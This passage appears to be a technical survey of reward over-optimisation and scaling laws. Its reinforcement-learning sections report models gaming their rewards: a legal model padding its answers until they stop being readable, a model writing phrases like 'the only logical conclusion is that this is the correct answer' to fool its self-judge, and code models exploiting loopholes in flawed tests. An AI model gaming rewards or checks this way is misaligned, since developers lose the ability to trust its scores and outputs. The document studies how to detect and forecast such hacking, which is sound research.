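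| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, the pessimistic rule avoided a clear loss but gained almost nothing. With the two strongest, it made little difference. Huang and colleagues also used the best β they had tried for each result, but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples even where a smaller n would have been better. A fair test of whether the rule can beat a well-chosen n would tune both settings on one set of problems and compare the two methods on another.

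## How the peak depends on the amount of preference data

A reward model trained on more comparisons can usually withstand more optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), proposes one. It combines the number of comparisons, M, with the KL divergence a developer allows, K:

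$$\text{achievable gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The gain in true reward over the starting model is limited by the smaller of two quantities, the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons and the optimisation budget in nats. The logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6, so a developer with 300,000 comparisons and a budget of 4 nats would benefit from more optimisation but not from more data.

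### Two limits on the gain

Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a simplified model. It has a large set of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting model picks a relevant answer without knowing the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The optimised model also sees the results of M comparisons, and its gain satisfies

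$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{KL}(P\|Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$$

Let P describe the optimised model and Q the starting model, and let f be t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Because rewards are normal under the starting model, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

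$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or about 1.41σ per unit of d. Best-of-n comes close to this, with about 1.3σ per unit of d when scores are normally distributed.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves the same kind of limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain for the best KL-penalised model is exactly the penalty strength multiplied by the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. This equals σ√(2K) for normal rewards but can be lower for others. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers worth 0 and 1, always giving the better one gains 0.5 at a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, below the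 limit of 0.59.

The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because it limits how many answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Since rewards are independent, the data contain no information about an answer that nobody compared, so its expected reward remains μ. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected advantage of the best relevant answer in the data. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which leads to the term log(1 + 2pM). With p = 1, the limit is 5.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and only 6.4σ for 300 million.

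To show that a developer can get near these limits, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 answers completely. The gain then grows like σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which they say is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. That is right for very large M if p stays fixed, but at 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01 the data limits differ by a factor of about two.

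### How far to let the budget grow

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget K close to log(pM). They argue that a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The advice is hard to apply because they do not estimate p, which they treat as a stylised measure of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. The table shows how much p matters with 300,000 comparisons.

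| p | Recommended budget, log(pM) (nats) | Equivalent n for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 815,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 81,500 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 8,150 |
| 0.001 | 5.7 | 815 |

The advice is more useful for adjusting a budget that a developer has already tuned. For any fixed p, ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats to the budget. But this increase depends on the bound used. The construction that ranks every pair supports only half of it, because its limit contains √M instead of M.

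The bound by Huang and colleagues suggests an even smaller slope. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is lowest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), where ε is the proxy's error and C measures how rarely the starting model gives the answers of an ideal policy. Under the added assumption that ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/M, the best n grows as the cube root of M.

| Basis | Extra KL budget for ten times the data (nats) | Factor by which n grows |
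|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of Aouad and colleagues | 2.3 | 10 |
| Their ranking construction | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Bound of Huang and colleagues | 0.77 | 2.2 |

Huang and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for cases where the ideal policy's probability for any answer is at most a fixed multiple of the starting model's. In those cases the recommended n grows with log(1/ε), so under the same assumption, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would only double n. None of these slopes comes from measured peaks.

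Stopping at a fixed divergence in nats also assumes that the training method uses divergence efficiently. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, but two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it. A reinforcement learning run stopped at log(pM) could therefore fall far short of the improvement the data support.

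### A limit that never turns down

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the upper limit is flat. The true reward could rise, level off or fall beneath it, so the limit does not predict a peak.

The proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct cannot produce a peak either. It scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward therefore equals the average gold reward for any method that chooses answers using only the prompt and the comparisons. A larger budget only widens the choice of methods, so the best achievable value of both averages cannot fall. The warning about over-optimisation comes from earlier experiments, not from the theorem.

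In the same model, a worse proxy could make the gain decline, for example by giving enormous scores to answers that nobody had compared. Strong optimisation would then bring the gain back to zero but not below it, as with the rare but enormous errors described earlier.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a related model in which the gain can become negative, because an arbitrary outcome is much worse than what an agent achieves with no information. In their example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies still, but a highly capable one pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world disastrously. Strongly optimising a proxy with too little information about the true reward then leaves the true reward below its starting level.

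In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. To reach a safe outcome with probability v, the proxy must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{s} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward, where s is the share of outcomes that are safe and a is the chance that any particular outcome is achievable. Take invented values of v = 0.5, s = 0.01 and a = one in a million. The proxy then needs about 2.3 million bits, and therefore at least 2.3 million comparisons, since each label supplies at most one bit.

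Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxies with arbitrarily little information still improve on the starting level if the optimisation pressure is low enough. Their model therefore allows both an early gain and a later loss, but it gives no equation for the peak. Language models resemble their model in one respect, since most possible strings of text are much worse than anything a trained language model normally writes.

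### Testing the law for data size

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, M, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest data set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000. Because the larger data sets also had more varied prompts, the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

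They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They calculated the gold reward of best-of-n for n up to 8,192, took the highest average for each proxy, and fitted a + b·f(M) to these maxima at ten data sizes. The table gives the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. R² is the share of variation that a fit explains. The last column, calculated separately, gives the R² each fit would have if the gains followed √log M exactly at ten sizes spaced as in the experiment.

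| f(M) | Measured R² | R² if √log M were exact |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.82 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.60 |

The results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but they cannot distinguish √log M from log M. Even with perfect data, the share of variation explained by the two fits would differ by only 0.002, and the better fit leaves four times that much unexplained.

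The order reverses for the smallest proxy when the labels are noisy, but the differences are not statistically significant. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them, and log M then fitted slightly better than √log M. With best-of-n, the R² was 0.954 for log M and 0.951 for √log M. When they replaced best-of-n with the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem, estimated by reweighting the same answers, the values were 0.949 and 0.947.

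They suggest that noisy labels need more data before the predicted pattern appears, but their proof does not establish how much more. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the gold reward, the proof's upper bound on the loss from noise drops below one standard deviation only at about 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The actual loss is presumably far smaller than the bound.

√log M fitted better in the other eight settings, and significantly better in the four that combined a larger proxy with clean labels. But for the 4-billion-parameter proxy, the R² of √log M fell to 0.972 and that of √M fell to 0.721. If √log M were exact, the R² of √M should have been 0.82, and random scatter alone would not lower it nearly as far as 0.721. The gains from a larger proxy therefore probably level off faster than √log M.

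The theory also fits the experiment only loosely. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so that data contained no comparisons between the answers that best-of-n was choosing among. Taken literally, the model with independent rewards predicts no gain in this case. The proxies still improved the answers because they had learned general features of good ones, which the model represents only through p. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, but skewed towards low scores.

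Small data sets may follow a different pattern. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. About three of the ten data set sizes in the newer experiment are at or below that threshold, although its proxies started from much more capable language models.

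### Peaks at the edge of the grid

The largest n tested, 8,192, corresponds to about 8.0 nats. If p is close to 1, the recommended budget exceeds this for any data set with more than about 3,000 comparisons, which includes seven of the ten. If p is 0.01 or less, every recommended budget is within the tested range or at its edge.

Aouad and colleagues define the peak as the highest gold reward on the grid, but do not report the n at which each peak occurred. They plot full curves for only four data sizes, all with the smallest proxy. If the highest value were at n = 8,192, the peak could be there or at a larger n. The experiment therefore tests how the highest measured gold reward grows with M, but not the advice that K should grow with log M, which would require the peaks' positions.

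As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the last point of each curve depends on only one answer per prompt, here 128 answers in all. If the gold rewards of those answers have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 0.09, so a small decline near the end of a curve could easily be due to chance. The reweighting method is limited in the same way, because putting all the probability on one of 8,192 answers gives a divergence of only 9.0 nats.

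A grid that ends too early could also affect the choice between the log M and √log M equations. Proxies trained on more data should peak later, so the grid would cut off their gains first. This would flatten the measured curve at large M and make √log M appear to fit better. Larger proxies should also peak later, and their gains levelled off fastest, which is consistent with this explanation. But a real slowdown would produce the same pattern, and stopping slightly before a flat peak would lower the measured gain only a little.

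More samples for the largest data sets would help to settle this. Drawing 60,000 answers per prompt, as Gao and colleagues did, would extend the grid to 10 nats. That is enough to see whether some of the curves turn down, but short of log(300,000), which is about 12.6 nats.

### Extrapolating to 300 million comparisons

The table compares the two equations beyond the data, assuming both match the measured gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It shows the increase in gain over the 600-comparison level, scaled so that the increase at 300,000 comparisons is 1.

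| Comparisons | √log M | log M |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 million | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| 300 million | 1.85 | 2.11 |

Within the measured range, the curves differ by at most 0.04. At 300 million comparisons, the log M prediction is about 14% higher than the √log M prediction, a modest disagreement for a thousandfold extrapolation. The unknown p adds to the disagreement, since fitting √log(1 + 2pM) with p = 0.01 through the same two points gives 1.74.

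The two formulas differ much more in their estimates of how much data to buy. Doubling the gain achieved at 300,000 comparisons would take 150 million comparisons if the gain follows log M, but about 1.2 billion if it follows √log M.

Both forecasts also assume that no abrupt change occurs as the data grow. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For the largest model, the training loss fell smoothly until about 12.6 million comparisons and then dropped suddenly. A curve fitted to the first 300,000 comparisons would not have predicted the drop.

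The benefit of more data also depended on the test. Wang and colleagues found that reward models of every size kept getting better at spotting deliberately flawed answers. On questions with a definite right answer, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, there was no clear trend with either more data or larger models. They suggest that some of these tests favour a particular style, such as longer answers, while style had less effect on their reward models' scores as training continued. The study measured losses on fixed comparisons rather than gold rewards after optimisation, so its results neither confirm nor refute √log M. But they suggest that a law measured against one gold reward model may not hold for human preferences.

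## Reinforcement learning runs in which quality fell early or suddenly

In some reinforcement learning runs, quality has fallen almost from the first step, and in others it has dropped so abruptly that earlier measurements showed no sign of it. In the usual account of over-optimisation, however, which the survey by Wang and colleagues shares, the proxy reward tracks real quality early in training, so a developer who relies on this account will assume that the start of a run is safe.

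### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question, here eight, and makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average. To provoke over-optimisation, they chose a proxy reward that measures only whether a response looks like legal writing:

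$$\text{proxy reward} = 1.0 \times \text{citations} + 0.7 \times \text{legal terms} + 0.3 \times \text{length}$$

Each feature is expressed in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped at three in either direction. A correct answer earns nothing.

The model learned to increase its reward by writing longer responses. The length reward rose with response length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in the 256-token generation limit. Average response length grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, and most responses ended without the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

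On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. Accuracy, which counts a missing answer as wrong, fell from 0.500 to 0.072. The loss of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.03, but it comes from a single training run.

After the collapse, the model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, compared with 56% before training. These are too few answers to tell whether its legal reasoning had improved or worsened. It is also unclear whether the model learned to avoid answering or reached the token limit before it could answer. Testing the trained model with a higher token limit would settle this.

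### Whether accuracy ever peaked

Sahoo and Shenk also measured accuracy early in the run, on a separate set of 84 questions:

| Step (of 476) | Logged KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05. The fall between steps 15 and 30 is five questions and could be chance. The fall between steps 15 and 45 is 14 questions, or about 2.2 standard errors if the measurements are independent. The proxy reward barely moved between steps 15 and 30 but had risen by step 45.

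Before training, the model got 54.2% right of the questions it answered in the set of 84. If it answered 90% of the set, the same share as in the larger set, its overall accuracy was about 0.49, so the 0.500 at step 15 is not evidence of improvement. Accuracy might have risen slightly and fallen back within the first 15 steps, but nothing in the reward would have caused this. The run looks like immediate decline, one of the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues describe.

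A parabola through the three accuracies peaks at about step 4, with an accuracy of 0.51. One more correct answer at step 30 would move the peak to about step 12, and one fewer would move it to 22 steps before training began.

The KL figures are probably averages per token. By the inequality that Wahi used, a model 0.00725 nats from its starting point can differ from it in accuracy by at most √(0.00725/2), or 0.06, but the measured fall was about 0.16. If the figures are per token, a 150-token response at step 45 had diverged by about 1.1 nats. Most of the early decline would then have happened below 1 nat, where the smooth curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning doesn't apply.

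### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied sudden declines in quality before most work on over-optimisation in language models had been done. They trained agents in four simulated environments (road traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) using nine flawed proxy rewards. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by increasing the number of parameters in their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

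The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at some network size, and the agent's behaviour visibly changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues called these changes phase transitions.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so that highway traffic never had to slow down.

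Stopping instead of merging can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are driving along a one-kilometre stretch. They travel at 25 metres per second if nobody merges and at 20 if the agent's car does. If the agent's car stops instead, it waits for ten minutes.

| Agent's behaviour | Average speed of the 21 cars (m/s) | Average journey time (s) |
|---|---|---|
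| Merges | 20.0 | 50 |
| Stops on the ramp | 23.8 | 67 |

Measurements from the smaller networks cannot reveal the switch, because all of those agents merge. These measurements show how speed and journey time change as merging improves, but not what happens when the car stops. Measuring more small networks would only refine the merging trend. A high correlation between the two rewards does not prevent such a switch either, since Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in most of their cases.

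Averaging over many prompts smooths Gao and colleagues' curves, but the traffic agent has only one task, so a switch in its behaviour appears in full. With only a few network sizes tested, a jump is hard to distinguish from a steep slope between two neighbouring sizes, but a forecast based on the smaller sizes would fail in either case.

### Language models that improved and then collapsed

In some recent language-model runs, quality does peak and then fall. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without using the correct answers. The reward came from the model's own estimate of the probability that its solution was right. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in a much longer run it then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to get high rewards for wrong solutions,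 for example by writing "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Averaging the judgements of four models did not prevent the collapse, but including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of training questions largely prevented it.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using a test suite with three known loopholes as the proxy. The pass rate on these tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on a complete test suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

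Beigi and colleagues report that sustained reward hacking, in which the model passes the flawed tests without solving the task, began at about step 164. By then, at least a quarter of its programs did this. True quality had already been falling for about 60 steps. During those steps, a growing number of programs passed the flawed tests but only part of the complete suite.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) dates the separation of reward and accuracy in one run to step 1,302, but accuracy on held-out questions had already fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000. A forecast of when hacking starts therefore can't be relied on to predict when quality peaks.

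### Forecasts from the starting model

How soon a model exploits a loophole depends partly on how often it already does so by accident. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the AI company secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. The third column of the table shows when half the stories contained the word.

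The last column is a simple forecast, calculated separately. It assumes that the odds of the word appearing grow by the same percentage at every step. The figures for the two most common words below both imply growth of about 25% per step, and the forecast uses that rate for all five words.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% | Simple forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
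| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 28 |

The forecast fails for the rare words because the model can't learn from a word it hasn't produced. With 128 stories per step, about four steps in five would at first contain no "Tuesday". The word's frequency therefore grows slowly until it appears regularly. In further experiments, the frequency of "silver" stayed near zero and then rose to about half within roughly 20 steps.

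Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made forecasts for mathematics training in which another language model judges the answers. Such judges sometimes accept a response consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues calculated each trick's exposure, the number of times per step that the starting model would earn a reward with it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

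Here N is the number of responses per step (256), p is the share of responses that use the trick, and a is the share of questions on which the judge accepts it. If 2% of responses use the trick and the judge accepts it on 60% of questions, the exposure is about 3.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model used one of the tricks, which was too few to study, so Lyu and colleagues planted 14 of the tricks in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning data could also contain cheating by accident. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that if 1% of fine-tuning examples contain cheating, the behaviour can return during later reinforcement learning.

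In the main experiment, a trick took off in 12 runs, and the first was always the one with the highest exposure. The number of steps before it took off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten new runs. In four of these runs they blocked one trick, and they correctly predicted which other trick would take off first in three of the four. In the other six they planted only two tricks, and each time they correctly predicted which would take off first and a range for when. However, their timing predictions were biased, as all six tricks took off early, after 62–73% of the predicted number of steps.

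Exposure did not predict how the runs developed. In several, a second trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first. The initial measurements also cover only known tricks, so they can miss others, just as measurements below one of Pan and colleagues' thresholds can miss behaviour that appears only above it.

### Forecasts from smaller runs

Other training choices can matter as much as the starting rate. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied programming tasks with loopholes and found that a model that cheated more often at first could take longer to reach the point of cheating most of the time. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task all affected the timing. Prime Intellect and Lyu and colleagues largely kept the training procedure fixed when they compared starting rates, so their results don't conflict with this finding.

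SimHack simulates a training run without training the model. For each task, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a cheat and any other outcome. At each step, it samples attempts from these probabilities, then updates them using rules learned from real runs, including how a successful cheat on one task affects the others.

Deng and colleagues fitted these rules to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used them to predict the step at which half of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts would be cheats. Across eight new training procedures, the predicted median step was wrong by 11.3% on average. The timing varies so much by chance that using five real runs of each procedure to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%.

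They also used the simulator to choose four task orders that should delay cheating. In real training, cheating became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. These predictions succeeded for a larger model, but the small runs already included the same loopholes and drew on the same pool of tasks. The simulation would not include a loophole that only the larger model could find.

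### Warning signs during training

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for a planted shortcut, such as self-praise, to an AI judge's score. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and never appeared in two others. They later used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is above 1 if good answers used the shortcut more often than bad ones.

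On each of two data sets, hacking came earlier when the ratio was higher. But similar ratios on different data sets preceded hacking at very different steps, with a ratio of 0.86 on one followed by hacking at step 301 and a ratio of 0.91 on the other followed by hacking at step 91. The ratio may help to rank shortcuts within a task, but the six settings were analysed afterwards, so they do not test whether it can forecast hacking.

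Beigi and colleagues instead questioned the model during training. They showed it programs that exploited the flawed tests and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Their score is the share of programs for which the model showed a clear grasp of all three points. Among checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate 20 training steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

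The score crossed 0.35 at about step 124. This gave a useful 40 steps of warning before sustained hacking, but the true pass rate had peaked more than 20 steps earlier. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, so the lead time it gives needs testing on new runs.

The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate rates of cheating too low to count directly. At the first checkpoint, the actual rate was about three in 10,000, but the estimate was about three in a billion. The trend in the estimates still identified which kinds of cheating would become common. The test used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It mostly compared a model trained on examples of cheating with models that were not, and EleutherAI considers that comparison too easy.

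### Choosing a checkpoint by held-out evaluation

A developer can measure directly when quality peaks by testing each checkpoint on held-out questions with known answers, and then keep the best one. In the legal run, testing 84 questions every 15 steps would have added about 18% to the number of responses generated and given a fairly strong warning by step 45, less than a tenth of the way through. The comparison should include the model from before training, which in that run was probably as good as any later checkpoint.

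The evaluation should not share the proxy's flaws. Sahoo and Shenk built a diagnostic score from citations, legal terms and length, the same features their reward used. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as accuracy collapsed, so choosing checkpoints by this score would have favoured some of the worst.

Checkpoints also need to be close together. If a shortcut can spread within 20 steps, as in Prime Intellect's experiments, a test every 50 steps could miss the entire transition. But comparing more checkpoints worsens the winner's curse, because the best score tends to overstate true accuracy by more. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 0.50 and their errors are independent, the best will score about 0.58 on average with 84 questions, and 0.54 with 320. A fresh set of questions is needed to estimate the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy.

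Rentschler and Roberts point out that stopping early avoids the collapse but leaves the flaw in the reward. Correcting the reward late may not undo everything the model has learned. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model to the complete test suite, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, the rate rose to 25% within 22 steps. In the original run, the checkpoint with the best true pass rate had taken about 64 steps to reach 25% hacking.

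## Dividing a training budget with fitted parabolas

Developers also use fitted parabolas to decide how large a language model to build before they start training. A fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, and some balance between the two works best. No reward model is involved, but developers again fit a quadratic to a few measurements, as Box and Wilson did, and then extrapolate its optimum to computing budgets up to thousands of times larger than any they tested.

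The quantity to minimise is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described it with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. (These α and β are unrelated to the coefficients of the over-optimisation curves.) Training takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), so at a fixed budget, doubling the model halves the data.

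At the best split, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from the second term as it lost from the third, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

$$N^* \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If α and β are equal, a developer with 100 times the compute should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. With the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the best use of 10²⁴ FLOPs is to train a model with 41 billion parameters on 4.04 trillion tokens.

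### One parabola for each budget

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. Developers most often copy the one known as Approach 2:

1. Choose several small compute budgets.
2. At each budget, train models of different sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows.
3. Fit a parabola to the final loss as a function of log N, and take its minimum.
4. Plot the minima against compute on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line (a power law), and extend it to the budget of the planned model.

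Step 3 interpolates, provided the tested sizes lie on both sides of the minimum. Step 4 extrapolates.

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and found that model size and training data should grow almost equally fast as compute increases, with exponents of 0.49 and 0.51. They then extrapolated this trend to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 190 times their largest test budget. DeepMind had already used that much compute to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Their three approaches put the optimal model size for this budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every test, including a large set of exam questions, where it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

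This confirmation run is strong evidence that Gopher was too large. It doesn't locate the minimum, because nobody trained a 40-billion or 100-billion-parameter model with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the line through their minima bent slightly at high budgets, so the extrapolated model sizes may still be too large.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrongly extrapolated that ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times as large, and developers built very large models accordingly. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues kept the same for every length of training. This made short runs look worse than necessary. Many of the models in the earlier study also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

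### Why a parabola misses the minimum

The loss curve at a fixed training budget is not a parabola, so fitting one puts the minimum in the wrong place. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens even when the data contain no noise and the tested model sizes are centred exactly on the true optimum.

Let w be the natural logarithm of N/N*, so that w = 0 at the optimum. At a fixed budget the formula for the loss becomes

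$$L = E + K\left(\frac{e^{-\alpha w}}{\alpha} + \frac{e^{\beta w}}{\beta}\right), \qquad K = \frac{\alpha A}{(N^*)^{\alpha}}$$

and expanding it in powers of w gives

$$L = \text{constant} + K\left[\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,w^2 - \frac{\alpha^2-\beta^2}{6}\,w^3 + \dots\right]$$

The cubic term makes the loss curve steeper on one side of its minimum than the other, and it vanishes only if α = β. With the published coefficients α is larger, so the loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones. Because a parabola is symmetric, the best-fitting one has its minimum too far towards large models, which implies training on too few tokens.

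The size of the shift follows from fitting a parabola to these two terms. For 15 equally spaced sizes between 1/k and k times the optimum, it is approximately

$$\text{shift in } \log N \approx 0.114\,(\alpha-\beta)\,(\log k)^2$$

Widening the grid from ±4× to ±16× doubles log k and so quadruples the error.

Czech and colleagues simulated the whole procedure with five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs and extended the line to 10²⁴. An earlier web version of the work, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, lists the resulting errors in the predicted number of tokens:

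| Grid | Chinchilla surface (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) | More asymmetric surface (α = 0.465, β = 0.155) |
|---|---|---|
| ±2× | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| ±4× | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| ±8× | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| ±16× | −5.1% | −23.1% |

The paper also gives a figure of 4.1% for the Chinchilla surface with the widest grid. This is the error in the intercept of the straight line from step 4, which is fitted as −0.578 when the true value is −0.555. The intercept is a base-10 logarithm, so the difference of 0.023 makes the recommended number of tokens 5.1% too low, which is the error that matters to a developer. Counting tokens in billions would change the intercepts to −9.578 and −9.555, which differ by only 0.24%, but the recommendation would still be 5.1% too low.

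Even the 5.1% error depends on coefficients that later work corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the exponents as 0.348 and 0.366. With those values, the approximate formula gives an error of 1.6% at ±16×, in the opposite direction. The two exponents can differ much more for other kinds of data. Czech and colleagues list published estimates of β/α from 0.55 for a multimodal model to 3.4 for a protein model.

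The shift is the same at every budget because compute affects only K, which stretches the curve vertically without moving the parabola's minimum. Asymmetry alone therefore doesn't affect the exponent in step 4, and the percentage error in tokens stays the same however far the line extends.

### Grids in the wrong place

Developers don't know the optimum before they run the experiment, so they must guess where to centre the grid. Czech and colleagues simulated two kinds of wrong guess. The first centred the grid on three times the optimal number of tokens at every budget. The second centred it on the optimum at the lowest budget and drifted to three times the optimum at the highest. The table shows the resulting errors in predicted tokens at 10²⁴ FLOPs on the Chinchilla surface.

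| Grid | Centred | Always 3× too high | Drifting to 3× too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2× | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% |
| ±4× | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| ±8× | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| ±16× | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |

Narrow grids now do worse. A ±2× grid centred on three times the optimum runs from 1.5 to 6 times the optimum, so it doesn't contain the minimum. The fitted minimum is then an extrapolation from the slope and curvature at larger values, where the curvature is different. A ±16× grid includes the minimum and many points on both sides. Its error is only 0.2% because the errors from asymmetry and from the offset happen to cancel.

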